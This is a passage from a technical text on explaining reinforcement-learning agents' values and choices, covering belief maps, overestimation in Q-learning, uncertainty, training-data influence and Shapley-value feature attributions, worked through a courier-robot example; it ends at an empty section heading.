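A plain table of Q-values has no such internal activity to read, so the agent must keep a separate record. Its belief map $H(s,a)$ is a list with one entry for every state and action in the task. Each entry is the discounted number of times the agent expects to be in that state and take that action, having started with $a$ in $s$. With $a^+$ again for the next action with the highest Q-value, the agent makes two updates after every step:

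$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big(r + \gamma\, Q(s',a^+) - Q(s,a)\big)$$

$$H(s,a) \leftarrow H(s,a) + \alpha\big(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, H(s',a^+) - H(s,a)\big)$$

The only new symbol is $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$, a list with a 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Where Q-learning adds a reward, the belief map adds a visit. Multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding up gives the Q-value:

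$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde s,\, \tilde a} H(s,a)_{\tilde s, \tilde a}\; R(\tilde s, \tilde a)$$

The proof is by induction. If both tables start at zero, the equation holds at the start because both sides are zero. If it holds before an update, it also holds afterward, because multiplying the belief-map rule by the rewards turns the 1 into $r$ and each $H$ into the matching $Q$, which gives the Q-learning rule. The proof requires that both updates use the same experience, step size and next action, and that each state and action has a fixed reward.

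For the courier, that last condition means treating a slip as a separate state. The table below gives the undiscounted expected visits for the true 10% slip rate and for the robot that slipped on 3 of its 50 training trips.

| State | Reward | Short route, true | Short route, in the robot's map | Long route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step | −1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Slip | −20 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
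| Delivery | +10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Visits times rewards | | 6 | 6.8 | 5 |

Reward decomposition gives the robot's damage value as −1.2, and the map shows that this comes from 0.06 expected slips, each with a penalty of 20.

The equation depends on the zeros at the start. Some designers give Q-values a high starting point, to encourage an agent to try everything. The agent then holds value that no expected visit accounts for. Subtracting the two rules shows what happens to this gap, $D = Q - \sum H R$:

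$$D(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,D(s,a) + \alpha\gamma\, D(s',a^+)$$

Rewards do not add to the gap, so with discounting it shrinks as the agent keeps visiting every state and action. The gap persists where the agent rarely goes, so the map explains the value poorly there.

The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, as Yau and colleagues acknowledge. A network starts from random weights, and an update for one state also changes its outputs for others. Errors in the map may not match errors in the Q-values, so the products add up only approximately to the Q-value. A user can still do the multiplication and compare the total with the Q-value.

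The size of a complete map is another difficulty. The standard Taxi game has 500 states and 6 actions, which make 3,000 state-action pairs. A complete map needs 3,000 entries for each pair, or nine million numbers, while the Q-table needs only 3,000.

### An older idea with the same mathematics

Neuroscientists and reinforcement-learning researchers already used a very similar idea, the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each starting state, it stores the expected discounted number of visits to every other state under a given policy. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) gives a version that also depends on the starting action and multiplies it by the rewards to get Q-values.

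The entries are generally not probabilities, because an agent can visit a state more than once. *Predictive representations* (2024) gives the example of a maze where an agent moving at random has an entry of 5.97 for a state near its starting point. For a state further away, on the way to the goal, the entry is 0.16 under the random policy and 0.66 under the optimal policy. The maze and the starting point are the same, so this difference comes entirely from the policy.

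The belief map differs from a successor representation mainly in how the agent uses it. A successor representation often helps an agent work out its values or adapt to new rewards, while the belief map is learned alongside ordinary Q-learning and has no part in choosing actions. The belief map also assumes that the agent will act greedily after the first action. An agent that keeps choosing at random needs a Sarsa-style update instead, like the rule in *The detour problem in a stochastic environment*. With that update, the Boltzmann courier at temperature 1 would have a slip entry of 0.073 for lifting the parcel, because it takes the short route on 73% of days.

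Both kinds of map can also predict quantities other than reward. *Accelerating Learning in Constructive Predictive Frameworks with the Successor Representation* (2018) points out that an agent with such a map can predict the accumulated amount of any signal from the signal's immediate value in each state. If every step uses 3 units of battery charge, the courier's table gives 6 units for the short route and 15 for the long one. These predictions hold only while the robot keeps its current policy, which does not take the battery into account.

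### Blackjack, Cartpole and Taxi

Yau and colleagues tried the maps on three small tasks. The most informative was Blackjack, a card game in which a player draws cards to get close to 21 and loses at once, or "goes bust", by exceeding it. The map of a poorly trained agent showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. Its values alone could not have shown this, because a low value for drawing a card could equally come from expecting the dealer to have a strong hand. The estimated chance of going bust is also easy to check against the rules. For example, a player who draws a card while holding 12 goes bust only on a ten or a picture card, which is 4 of the 13 ranks, or about 31%.

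In Cartpole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and the maps show the positions it expects the cart and pole to pass through. Maps learned with a deep network were fuzzier. In Taxi, the maps show the squares the taxi expects to cross on its way to a passenger and then to the destination. Saulières reproduces one episode in which a square's colour is stronger the more confident the agent is of reaching it. The paper also compares maps to highlight squares that appear in one but not the other.

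The conference reviews show how hard such pictures are to interpret. One reviewer looked at the Taxi figures and could not see the bias that the paper attributed to the deep agent, and asked whether the Cartpole maps showed anything more than reasonable behaviour. The same reviewer accepted that the Blackjack case shows a real mismatch between the agent's expectations and the game, but considered the example engineered. The meta-review objected that the whole method assumes such mismatches exist, and asked for evidence that they occur in the real world, which three toy tasks can't provide.

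Another reviewer asked how anyone could confirm that the maps show the agent's intent, and suggested using them to change its behaviour, much as Bush and colleagues later did with Sokoban plans. That test can't work for a belief map, because the agent chooses actions by their Q-values and doesn't use the map. The argument that the map is faithful therefore has to rest on the equation. When the Q-values are stored in a table that starts at zero, the map accounts exactly for the values a greedy agent uses to choose, but the argument is weaker for a deep network.

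### Simulating the future instead

The main alternative is to run the policy forward. *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) presents a way to do this in response to a user's question. In its example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster, and a user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up.

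The method turns the user's suggestion into a second policy. It adds to the agent's values $Q_t$ another set, $Q_I$, that favours the suggested actions:

$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The rewards used to train $Q_I$ shrink with distance from the current state, so the new policy follows the user's suggestion at first and gradually returns to what the agent learned. A transition model then simulates both policies. Classifiers translate the simulated states into terms such as "next to a forest" or "in a trap", and the explanation lists the consequences that occur under only one policy.

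The method gets a single path for each policy by taking the most probable transition at every step. Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can leave out much of what may happen. In the courier example, the most probable short trip has no slip, so a comparison with the long route would report three fewer steps and no disadvantage. The return on that path is 8, although the short route's value is only 6. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that one could instead build a full chain of possible states with their probabilities. Ruggeri and colleagues also say that the method needs a fully known model of the environment, but the 2018 paper allows for a learned one.

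Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people, who tended to prefer explanations of a whole policy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The survey measured preference rather than understanding, and the researchers note that the best single action in their grid was mostly obvious. Showing only the contrast may not help people. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) found that complete explanations were generally more effective than contrastive ones when they were the same length or shorter.

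*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) uses only recordings of what the agent did and which states followed, so it can be applied by an outsider who has neither a simulator nor access to the agent. The method describes the states in terms a person can read and estimates how often each action and each next state occurs. A user then proposes something the agent may be trying to do, such as delivering soup, and the method computes how strongly the agent intends it at any moment. This is also a post-hoc account of what an agent is trying to bring about, but it needs no Q-values.

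### What training taught, or what will happen

Simulation shows what the present policy will do, while a belief map shows what training taught the agent to expect. In an accurate simulator, the courier slips on 10% of short trips. Its map has 0.06 instead, and its estimate of 6.8 is based on that figure. The reviewer who asked what the maps add to simulation wrote, after reading the reply, that this difference was what had been missing.

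A simulator fitted to the same 50 training trips would also give a slip rate of 6%, so it would repeat the robot's mistake. It could still differ from the map where learning is unfinished. After two successful walks in Murphy's corridor, a simulator fitted to them would contain the whole route to the goal, but the map for the earliest of the last three moves would still have no entry for the rewarded final step. The agent therefore estimates the value of that move as 0.

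Suppose the floor along the short route ices over and the chance of a slip rises to 30%. An up-to-date simulator would put the short route's value at 8 − 0.3 × 20 = 2. If the greedy courier has stopped learning, its map still has 0.06 expected slips and its estimate remains 6.8, so it will keep taking the short route.

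## When is a high value an error, and how uncertain is it?

The courier robot's estimate of 6.8 was too high even before the floor iced over. Explaining it as a prediction of quick delivery and few slips would be faithful to the estimate but would mislead a user about the route.

The error can be much larger. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt trained a Q-learning agent on roulette. It could bet a dollar in 170 ways or walk away, which earned nothing. Nearly every bet loses about five cents on average, so the best plan is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates with a common step-size schedule, the agent valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Reward decomposition could split such a value into winnings and stakes that add up to it exactly, but the value would still be wrong.

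### The maximum of noisy estimates

*Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thrun and Schwartz, 1993) traces the error to the maximum in the Q-learning update. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 5, and each estimate is 5 plus an independent error from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each action's estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high on average, because an action is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive.

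Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a single error is below $x$, and $f(x)$ the density of the errors. All $m$ errors are below $x$ with probability $F(x)^m$. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest error, and so its average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big(\max_a \epsilon_a\big) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\, m f(x) F(x)^{m-1}\, dx$$

For ten actions the integral is 1.54, so the highest estimate averages about 6.5. It would average about 5.6 with two actions and 7.5 with a hundred. The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the estimates being normally distributed. The highest estimate is never below the estimate for the best action, so if the estimates are right on average, its average can't be below that action's true value.

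The highest estimate can be too high even when the errors are not random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves this for $m$ equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean squared error of $C$. The highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, whatever caused the errors. With ten actions and $C = 1$, it is too high by at least one third.

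The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. Thrun and Schwartz note that it disappears when the best action is so much better that no error could change the ranking. The courier is close to that case. After fifty training trips, its estimate for the short route has a standard deviation of about 0.85. If its estimate for the long route is exact, the higher of the two estimates averages only 0.06 above the true 6, so the excess in the 6.8 estimate is mostly luck. If the true slip rate were 15%, making both routes worth 5, the higher estimate would average 5.4.

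### How the error spreads

Q-learning uses the highest estimate in one state to update the values of earlier actions, which is called bootstrapping. In the tied case, lifting the parcel would get an estimate of about 5.4 instead of 5, although lifting involves no chance. In a longer task, the excess passes back to each earlier step, where taking the highest estimate adds more. If every state had ten equal actions with fresh errors of standard deviation 1, the excess $b$ would settle where $b = \gamma(b + 1.54)$, at about 152 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

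That is an extreme case, because errors normally shrink as an agent learns. But *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) describes an experiment that kept adding zero-mean noise to the next step's values, and Q-learning's estimates settled above the optimal values. A Sarsa-style target averages over the next actions' values instead of taking the highest, so such noise tends to cancel out.

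If every value were too high by the same amount, a greedy agent would still choose correctly. But uneven errors can reverse its preferences, especially far from a goal, where discounting leaves only tiny differences between neighbouring steps. For a goal worth 1 that is 60 steps away, with five actions per state, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning is expected to fail if errors can exceed 0.0094. In their simulated robot task, one type of network often gave values that were too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1. Anyone who knows the reward function can catch a value above the highest possible return without running the agent. The courier's short route can never return more than 8, so any higher value for it is an error.

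Van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN, a deep-network version of Q-learning, overestimated values in all 49 Atari games they tested. In two of the games, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. In Pong, it overestimated values slightly but still played optimally, so an inflated value doesn't prove that the choice was bad.

The standard remedy, double Q-learning, keeps two sets of estimates trained on separate experience. One set picks the next action and the other supplies its value:

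$$Q_1(s,a) \leftarrow Q_1(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma\, Q_2\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_1(s',a')\big) - Q_1(s,a)\Big)$$

In the ten-action example, the errors in $Q_2$ don't depend on which action $Q_1$ ranks highest, so the $Q_2$ value for that action averages 5. When the actions differ in true value, the method can underestimate the highest one, because $Q_1$ sometimes ranks a worse action first.

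Overestimation is still common in deep networks. Double DQN, the usual deep version of this remedy, takes its second set of estimates from an older copy of the same network, so the two sets share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. Training two sets of estimates reduced overestimation in 42 games, but putting them in entirely separate networks often led to underestimation.

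More training reduces overestimation, but slowly. *ADDQ* (2025) proves for a simple task with $k$ actions, $n$ episodes and reward noise $\sigma$ that Q-learning's expected excess is at least of the order of $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$, so halving this bound takes four times as many episodes. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate error bounds for overestimates and underestimates. The bound for underestimates is tighter, but Lee warns that the difference need not appear in every training run. Knowing which algorithm trained an agent therefore doesn't show whether a particular value is too high.

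### Actions missing from the data

Value estimates can be least accurate for actions the agent has never tried. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour. Suppose the courier's record covers only its two routes, but its network also outputs a value for cutting across a loading yard. The record has no data on the yard, so this value depends on how the network generalises. If it comes out at 9, the greedy robot will cross the yard. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the error then grows as the maximum selects the optimistic value and bootstrapping passes it on to estimates for earlier states. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that even in a plain table, an untried action can be chosen because it keeps a high random starting value.

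*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named this problem extrapolation error. Its causes include missing data and small samples that misrepresent what usually follows an action, like the courier's three slips in fifty trips. Training can also cause it by concentrating on situations common in the record instead of those the new policy will encounter.

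In one experiment with a simulated hopping robot, two agents learned from the same stream of experience, but only one collected it. The other performed worse in every trial, and its value estimates were unstable. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps of an expert's behaviour. It soon began to choose actions the expert would not have taken, and its estimates diverged. An agent that can still explore may correct such a mistake by trying the action, but one that learns from a fixed record cannot.

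A common solution is to be pessimistic, subtracting a penalty $\Gamma$ that is large where data are sparse:

$$\tilde{Q}(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - \Gamma(s,a)$$

A penalty of 5 lowers the yard's value from 9 to 4, and the robot stays on the short route. The robot still estimates the reward at 9 and avoids the yard because it has too little evidence about it, so an explanation that it "expects little reward in the yard" would be unfaithful. A chart of the value's parts should therefore show the penalty separately from the rewards.

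### Checking an estimate

The most direct check is to take the action many times, follow the agent's policy afterwards, and compare the average return with the estimate. This can take many runs. The courier's returns on the short route have a standard deviation of 6, so the gap between 6.8 and 6 reaches twice the standard error only after about 225 trips. If a complete model of the environment exists, model checking can give the exact value.

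Van Hasselt et al. and Nagarajan et al. averaged this comparison over all the states their agents visited. The average is enough to show that an algorithm overestimates in general, but it is less useful for explaining one value, because errors in different states can cancel out and the agent rarely takes the actions it values least.

When nobody can run the policy, its estimated values can be compared with recorded returns, though this is a weaker check. *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot* (2025) compares several algorithms' starting values with an average recorded return of −1.36. The values were generally higher than this, and conservative Q-learning, which deliberately keeps its estimates low, came closest. But the recorded returns come from the behaviour that produced the data. A better policy could achieve a higher return, so part of the gap may be improvement rather than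 error.

Another check is to take the action that one estimator ranks highest and evaluate it with a second, independently trained estimator. In the ten-action example, the first estimator's value for its top-ranked action averages 6.5, and the second estimator's value for the same action averages 5. A large drop is a warning sign. Agreement is weaker evidence that the value is right, because experiments by Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that estimators that share network layers or training data also share errors.

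An explainer can also look for similar cases in the training data. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) estimate a policy's value from records of other behaviour by averaging over similar past cases. If an important record leads to a state from which no similar case shows the policy's next action, they conclude that the data cannot support any estimate of the policy's value. In a cancer-treatment simulation, this rule flagged an estimate that was off by 38%.

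### What an average hides

Even a correct value of 6 doesn't show how much the return varies, which users may care about. The short route returns 8 nine times in ten and −12 the other time, while the long route always returns 5. Someone sending a fragile parcel might reasonably prefer the long route despite its lower average return.

Distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos introduced in its modern form in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning* (2017), has the agent learn the probabilities of different returns as well as their average. If $Z(s,a)$ is the random return after an action, its Bellman equation is

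$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

where the $D$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. On the courier's second step, the return is 9 with probability 0.9 and −11 with probability 0.1. The first step adds −1 to both, which gives 8 and −12. Their network has 51 fixed possible returns for each action and outputs a probability for each one. In every update it takes the distribution for the next state, shrinks its returns by $\gamma$, shifts them by the reward just received, and divides the probability among the nearest of the 51 values.

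This agent still chooses the action with the highest average return. A chart of the distribution shows a user what may happen, but its shape affects the choice only through the average. Because the agent still takes a maximum over averages, the distributions can also be too optimistic.

The learned distribution describes chance uncertainty. After the 50 training trips, the courier's distribution would give a slip a probability of 6%, without showing how little experience that estimate is based on. An ensemble, a group of estimators trained separately or on different samples of the data, can show this knowledge uncertainty. Suppose each member learns from 50 trips drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the original 50. The members' value estimates will then have a standard deviation of about 0.67. More than nine in ten members will estimate a slip rate between 2% and 12%, and about one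 in a hundred will value the short route below the long one.

| Short route | After 50 trips, 3 slips | After 5,000 trips, 500 slips |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated value | 6.8 | 6 |
| Estimated chance of a slip | 6% | 10% |
| Standard deviation of single returns | 4.7 | 6 |
| Standard deviation across the ensemble | 0.67 | 0.08 |

A single error bar that combined the two standard deviations would still be wide after 5,000 trips, and a user might wrongly conclude that the robot needed more training. A clearer display would show "about 6 slips in 100 trips" and, separately, "based on 50 trips; the true figure could be from 2 to 12".

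Ensembles are less dependable for actions like crossing the yard. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that unfamiliar actions carry more knowledge uncertainty and are more likely to have large errors. Networks trained on different samples should then disagree about these actions, which would warn the user. But the samples all come from the same record, and none includes the yard. If the networks also generalise in the same way, they may all output values close to 9.

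### Tracing a value to training experience

A user who doubts a value may want to know which experiences it came from. The simplest method is to remove one record, estimate the value again and see how much it changes. With $\hat q_{-j}$ for the estimate without record $j$, the record's influence is

$$I_j(s,a) = \hat q_{-j}(s,a) - \hat q(s,a)$$

Removing one of the courier's three slips leaves 2 slips in 49 trips and raises the estimate from 6.8 to 7.18. Removing a clean trip instead lowers the estimate by only 0.02.

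Gottesman and colleagues found a way to calculate such influences exactly without refitting the model for each record. They applied it to the treatment of low blood pressure in intensive care, using 6,863 recorded steps from 346 patients, and found six steps that each changed the estimated value of a treatment policy by more than 5%. One, with an influence of 29%, showed a sudden, untreated fall in blood pressure, which an intensive-care doctor judged to be either a measurement error or a harmless brief dip. In another, the recorded time of a treatment seemed to be wrong. After corrections, neither step had an unusually large influence.

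By the same 5% standard, each of the courier's slips would be worth reviewing, since each changes the estimate by 5.6%. But all three slips really happened. The estimate was inflated because other slips didn't occur, and no method that removes records can identify those missing slips.

In 2023, Deshmukh and colleagues proposed tracing an agent's decisions to groups of whole trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards. Their method converts each trajectory into a list of numbers and clusters similar ones. For each cluster, it trains a new agent on the data without that cluster. If the new agent chooses a different action from the original agent in some state, the omitted cluster becomes a candidate explanation for the original choice. The method favours the candidate whose removal changes the data least.

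Abdel Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'*, tried to reproduce the results. In a grid world, the starting value was 0.307 with the full data and 0.287 without the cluster that explained half of the decisions, the largest drop for any cluster. But in the video game Q\*Bert, one of the reduced datasets gave a higher starting value than the full data, contrary to the original claim. They also could not confirm that people can identify the responsible trajectories, because the original study was too limited.

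Both teams treat a higher starting value as a sign of a better policy, which is questionable because the value is the agent's own estimate. Removing data could raise it by leaving more room for extrapolation error. Long trajectories can also contain several behaviours, so *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) traces actions to shorter segments rather than whole trajectories.

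Tracing is harder when the agent is still collecting its own data. Without an early slip, the courier might have taken the short route more often and gathered different experience later. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by looking at one round of training at a time. It studies PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, and scores each record by how far its training update pushes the network towards a chosen target, such as a higher probability for a certain action. These scores explain a change in the policy rather than a Q-value, but the most harmful records tended to have wrong estimates of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average. In one grid game, these records included poor moves that the agent had rated as good.

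A record's effect in a single round of training can be misleading. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed the effects of records through later rounds and found examples in Lunar Lander that looked harmful at first but helped in the long run. They then removed groups of records, trained again with fresh experience, and compared the measured effects with the predicted ones. On two simulated walking robots, the rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, against 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later effects. This test covered only two rounds of training. The new method is better, but its correlations are too low to support telling a user that particular experiences made the agent act as it does.

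## Which features of the situation drive the value and the choice?

Rewards, future states and training records can all help to explain a value, but a user may want to know which part of the robot's current observations made it favour the short route. An agent's state usually consists of several readings, called features, such as its position or the condition of the floor.

Hiding one feature at a time to see what changes doesn't work when features overlap. Suppose the courier robot has a floor sensor and a warning light that comes on whenever the floor is icy. If the robot can infer the floor's condition from either one, hiding just one changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant even though hiding both would change the robot's behaviour. A better test hides features in every combination and averages the results. The Shapley value is a standard way to do this.

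### Sharing credit among features

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. Let $F$ be the set of players and $w(C)$ the payoff that a group $C$ can get without the others. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big(w(C \cup \{i\}) - w(C)\big)$$

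The bracketed term is what player $i$ adds by joining the group $C$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the players in $C$ arrive before $i$ if everyone arrives in random order.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate Shapley values with a parliament of 100 members. Two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Passing a motion takes a majority, so no party can do it alone, but any two can. If the parties join a coalition one at a time, the second to join always gives it a majority. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the party with two seats.

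Shapley proved that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the difference between the payoff with all the players and the payoff with none. Two players who always add the same amount as each other get equal shares, and a player who never adds anything gets zero. If the payoff is a weighted sum of two other payoffs, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares of those two.

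To explain an agent, we treat the features as the players and let $w(C)$ be the number we want to explain when only the features in $C$ are known. The shares add up to the difference between that number with every feature known and a baseline with every feature hidden, so they don't explain the baseline itself.

### Three quantities and three ways to hide features

A trained policy needs all its features as input, so someone has to decide how to handle missing ones. Beechey and colleagues published a framework for this, SVERL, in 2023 and extended it in 2025. It applies Shapley's formula separately to behaviour, outcomes and predictions, with a different $w(C)$ for each.

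For behaviour, $w(C)$ is the average probability of the action over all the states that match the known features, weighted by how often the agent visits them:

$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big(\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C\big)$$

The argument for this average is that, among rules that use only the features in $C$, it has the smallest mean squared difference from the agent's real probabilities.

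For outcomes, $w(C)$ is the return the agent would actually get if it used these averaged probabilities whenever it was in state $s$ and its normal policy everywhere else. Hiding a feature can then change the return only by changing what the agent does in $s$. For predictions, the agent's behaviour stays the same and $w(C)$ averages the estimated returns:

$$\hat{v}_s(C) = \mathbb{E}\big(\hat{v}(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big)$$

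Here $\hat v(s)$ estimates the value of the whole state. Beechey and colleagues say the same approach would work for Q-values.

In one example, a car follows road signs at two junctions. The first sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the second points left and shows 2 miles, so the car turns right and then left. Each turn gives a reward of −1 and arriving gives 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. A wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map and ends the trip with a return of −1. The sign's direction or distance alone is enough to identify the junction, so the returns change only when both are hidden.

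| Quantity | Junction | One or both features known | Both hidden | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the turn taken | First | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Probability of the turn taken | Second | 1 | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Return obtained | First | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Return obtained | Second | 9 | 4 | +2.5 |
| Predicted return | First | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Predicted return | Second | 9 | 8.5 | +0.25 |

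With both features hidden, the car could be at either junction, so it turns each way half the time. Revealing the direction first raises the probability of the correct turn by 0.5, and revealing it after the distance adds nothing, so the direction's average contribution is 0.25. At the second junction, a random turn returns 9 half the time and −1 otherwise, for an average of 4. At the first junction, the return is 8 either way because both routes are equally long. The baseline for predictions is 8.5, halfway between 8 and 9.

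At the first junction, the sign's direction contributes positively to the turn, nothing to the return and negatively to the predicted return, so a single "importance" score could not show all three contributions.

Adding a feature can also reduce the return. In a five-cell grid from the same paper, an agent in one cell should go north. It does so with probability 6/7 when given no features, but only 2/3 when given just its vertical position, because the best action in another cell in the same row is to go east. The vertical position therefore gets a share of about −0.17 of the return from that cell.

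### Conditional and marginal hiding

The distance gets half the credit for the turn, even though the car doesn't use it, because conditional hiding fills in hidden features with values that occur together with the known ones. A distance of 10 miles occurs only at the first junction, where the arrow points right, so the distance alone is enough to fill in the arrow.

The alternative, marginal hiding, draws the hidden features without regard to the known ones:

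$$\tilde{\pi}_s^a(C) = \mathbb{E}\big(\pi(a \mid s_C, S_{\bar C})\big)$$

where $\bar C$ stands for the hidden features. For a car that reads only the direction, this gives 0.5 to the direction and 0 to the distance. But it also requires the car's response to signs that don't exist, such as one that points right and shows 2 miles. A neural network will produce an output for such a sign, but that output may mean nothing.

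The courier with a floor sensor and a warning light faces the same choice. Suppose half of all days are icy and the Boltzmann robot, at temperature 1, has learned that the slip rate is 10% on a dry floor and 30% on an icy one. It takes the short route with probability 73% on dry days and 5% on icy days, which averages 39%. The explanation for a dry day must account for the 34 percentage points between 73% and the average. If the policy reads only the sensor, marginal hiding attributes all 34 points to the sensor, while conditional hiding attributes 17 to the sensor and 17 to the light.

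An engineer deciding which part to repair needs the marginal answer, because disconnecting the light would change nothing. Someone who wants to know which observations are associated with the robot's choice may prefer the conditional one. Beechey and colleagues mainly use conditional hiding. They argue that outputs for impossible states can't be interpreted, and that a share of exactly zero would be rare anyway because neural networks tend to use every input to some extent. These are good reasons to distrust marginal hiding when features are closely linked, but they don't show that conditional shares describe how the policy works. They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms.

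Averaging the shares over many days would make it look as if no feature mattered. On icy days the floor's condition accounts for −34 points, which cancels the +34 on dry days. Beechey and colleagues prove that, with conditional hiding, every feature's average share is zero for both behaviour and predictions if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them.

The shares also leave out the temperature, since it isn't a feature of the state. At a temperature of 0.5, the same floor would account for 44 points instead of 34.

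### Why a value estimate does not explain a choice

Beechey and colleagues show the difference most clearly with Tic-Tac-Toe. The agent plays perfectly against a perfect opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is zero from every state. In the position they examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and will win unless the agent plays in the bottom-centre square.

All nine squares correctly have a share of zero in the predicted return, because the prediction is zero in every state. In the explanation of the outcome, the opponent's two marks have the largest shares. If they were hidden, the agent might not block the line, and then it would lose.

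The same feature can contribute to the two explanations with opposite signs. In a small version of Mastermind, a code-breaking game, the agent must find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the correct position. This clue increases both the probability of its next guess, BA, and the return it can get by guessing well. But the clue's share of the predicted return is negative, because it leaves two possible codes, while a clue of zero would have left only BB.

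A state's value is a single number, so dividing it among features can't show why the agent chose one action over another. Dividing the chosen action's Q-value isn't enough either, because much of that value may be common to every action, and an actor-critic agent doesn't use its values to choose actions. Several earlier studies nevertheless applied SHAP, a software package for computing Shapley values, to an agent's value function. Beechey and colleagues point out that this explains the value function's prediction, and that reading it as an explanation of the agent's behaviour can mislead.

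Sometimes the explanations of the value and the choice do coincide. In a dice game from the same paper, the agent may re-roll either of two dice and earns a reward if the game ends with a total of 10 or more. A die has a negative share of the predicted return exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. With a 3 and a 6, for example, the shares are −0.22 and +0.23, and the best policy re-rolls the 3. Tic-Tac-Toe shows that this rule may not hold in other games.

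### Explaining the gap between two actions

For an agent that chooses by comparing Q-values, the number to explain is the gap between them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, call the resulting shares counterfactual Shapley values. Their payoff is the value of the best action minus the value of an alternative:

$$w(C) = Q^C(s_C, a^*) - Q^C(s_C, a)$$

In one grid world, the agent's state consists of a row and a column. In the top-left cell, the row's share of the value is 3.2 for both moving right and the next-best action, while the column's share is 7.8 for moving right and 5.8 for the next-best action. The column therefore accounts for the whole gap of 2 between the two values. In another cell with the same gap, the row's share of the gap is −1.2 and the column's is 3.2, because the actions lead to different neighbouring cells.

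Shi and colleagues train a new policy for every combination of features $C$, so the shares they compute from $Q^C$ partly describe what other agents could learn from less information. Beechey and colleagues reject this approach for explaining an existing agent because a retrained policy may not converge, and if the original was imperfect, the new one need not resemble it. The experiments by Shi and colleagues also give only illustrative examples and don't test whether the shares match what determined the agent's choice.

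Shares of the gap can also be computed without retraining, by averaging the existing agent's Q-values over matching states, as SVERL does for predictions. For the courier, the short route's lead over the long one is +1 on dry days and −3 on icy days, which averages −1. On a dry day, the floor's condition therefore has a share of +1 − (−1) = +2. As with reward types, dividing that share by a Boltzmann policy's temperature gives the feature's share of the log-odds.

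### Continuous actions

When the action is a quantity, such as a speed, a policy often draws it from a normal distribution. Beechey and colleagues cover the case where the distribution's mean depends on the state and its variance is fixed. They apply Shapley's formula to the mean but give no worked example.

Suppose the courier robot draws its speed with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second, around a mean of 1.0 on dry floors and 0.6 on icy ones. If the two are equally common, the dry floor's share is +0.2, which lifts the mean from 0.8 to 1.0. If the robot drives at 1.3 on a dry floor, the other 0.3 came from the draw. The framework also doesn't explain why the standard deviation is 0.2 rather than 0.05. If the variance is fixed, it doesn't depend on the state, so an explanation would have to come from the policy's design or training. In other policies, including those that soft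 actor-critic usually trains, features of the state do affect the spread, but shares of the mean don't show that effect.

### Approximating the shares

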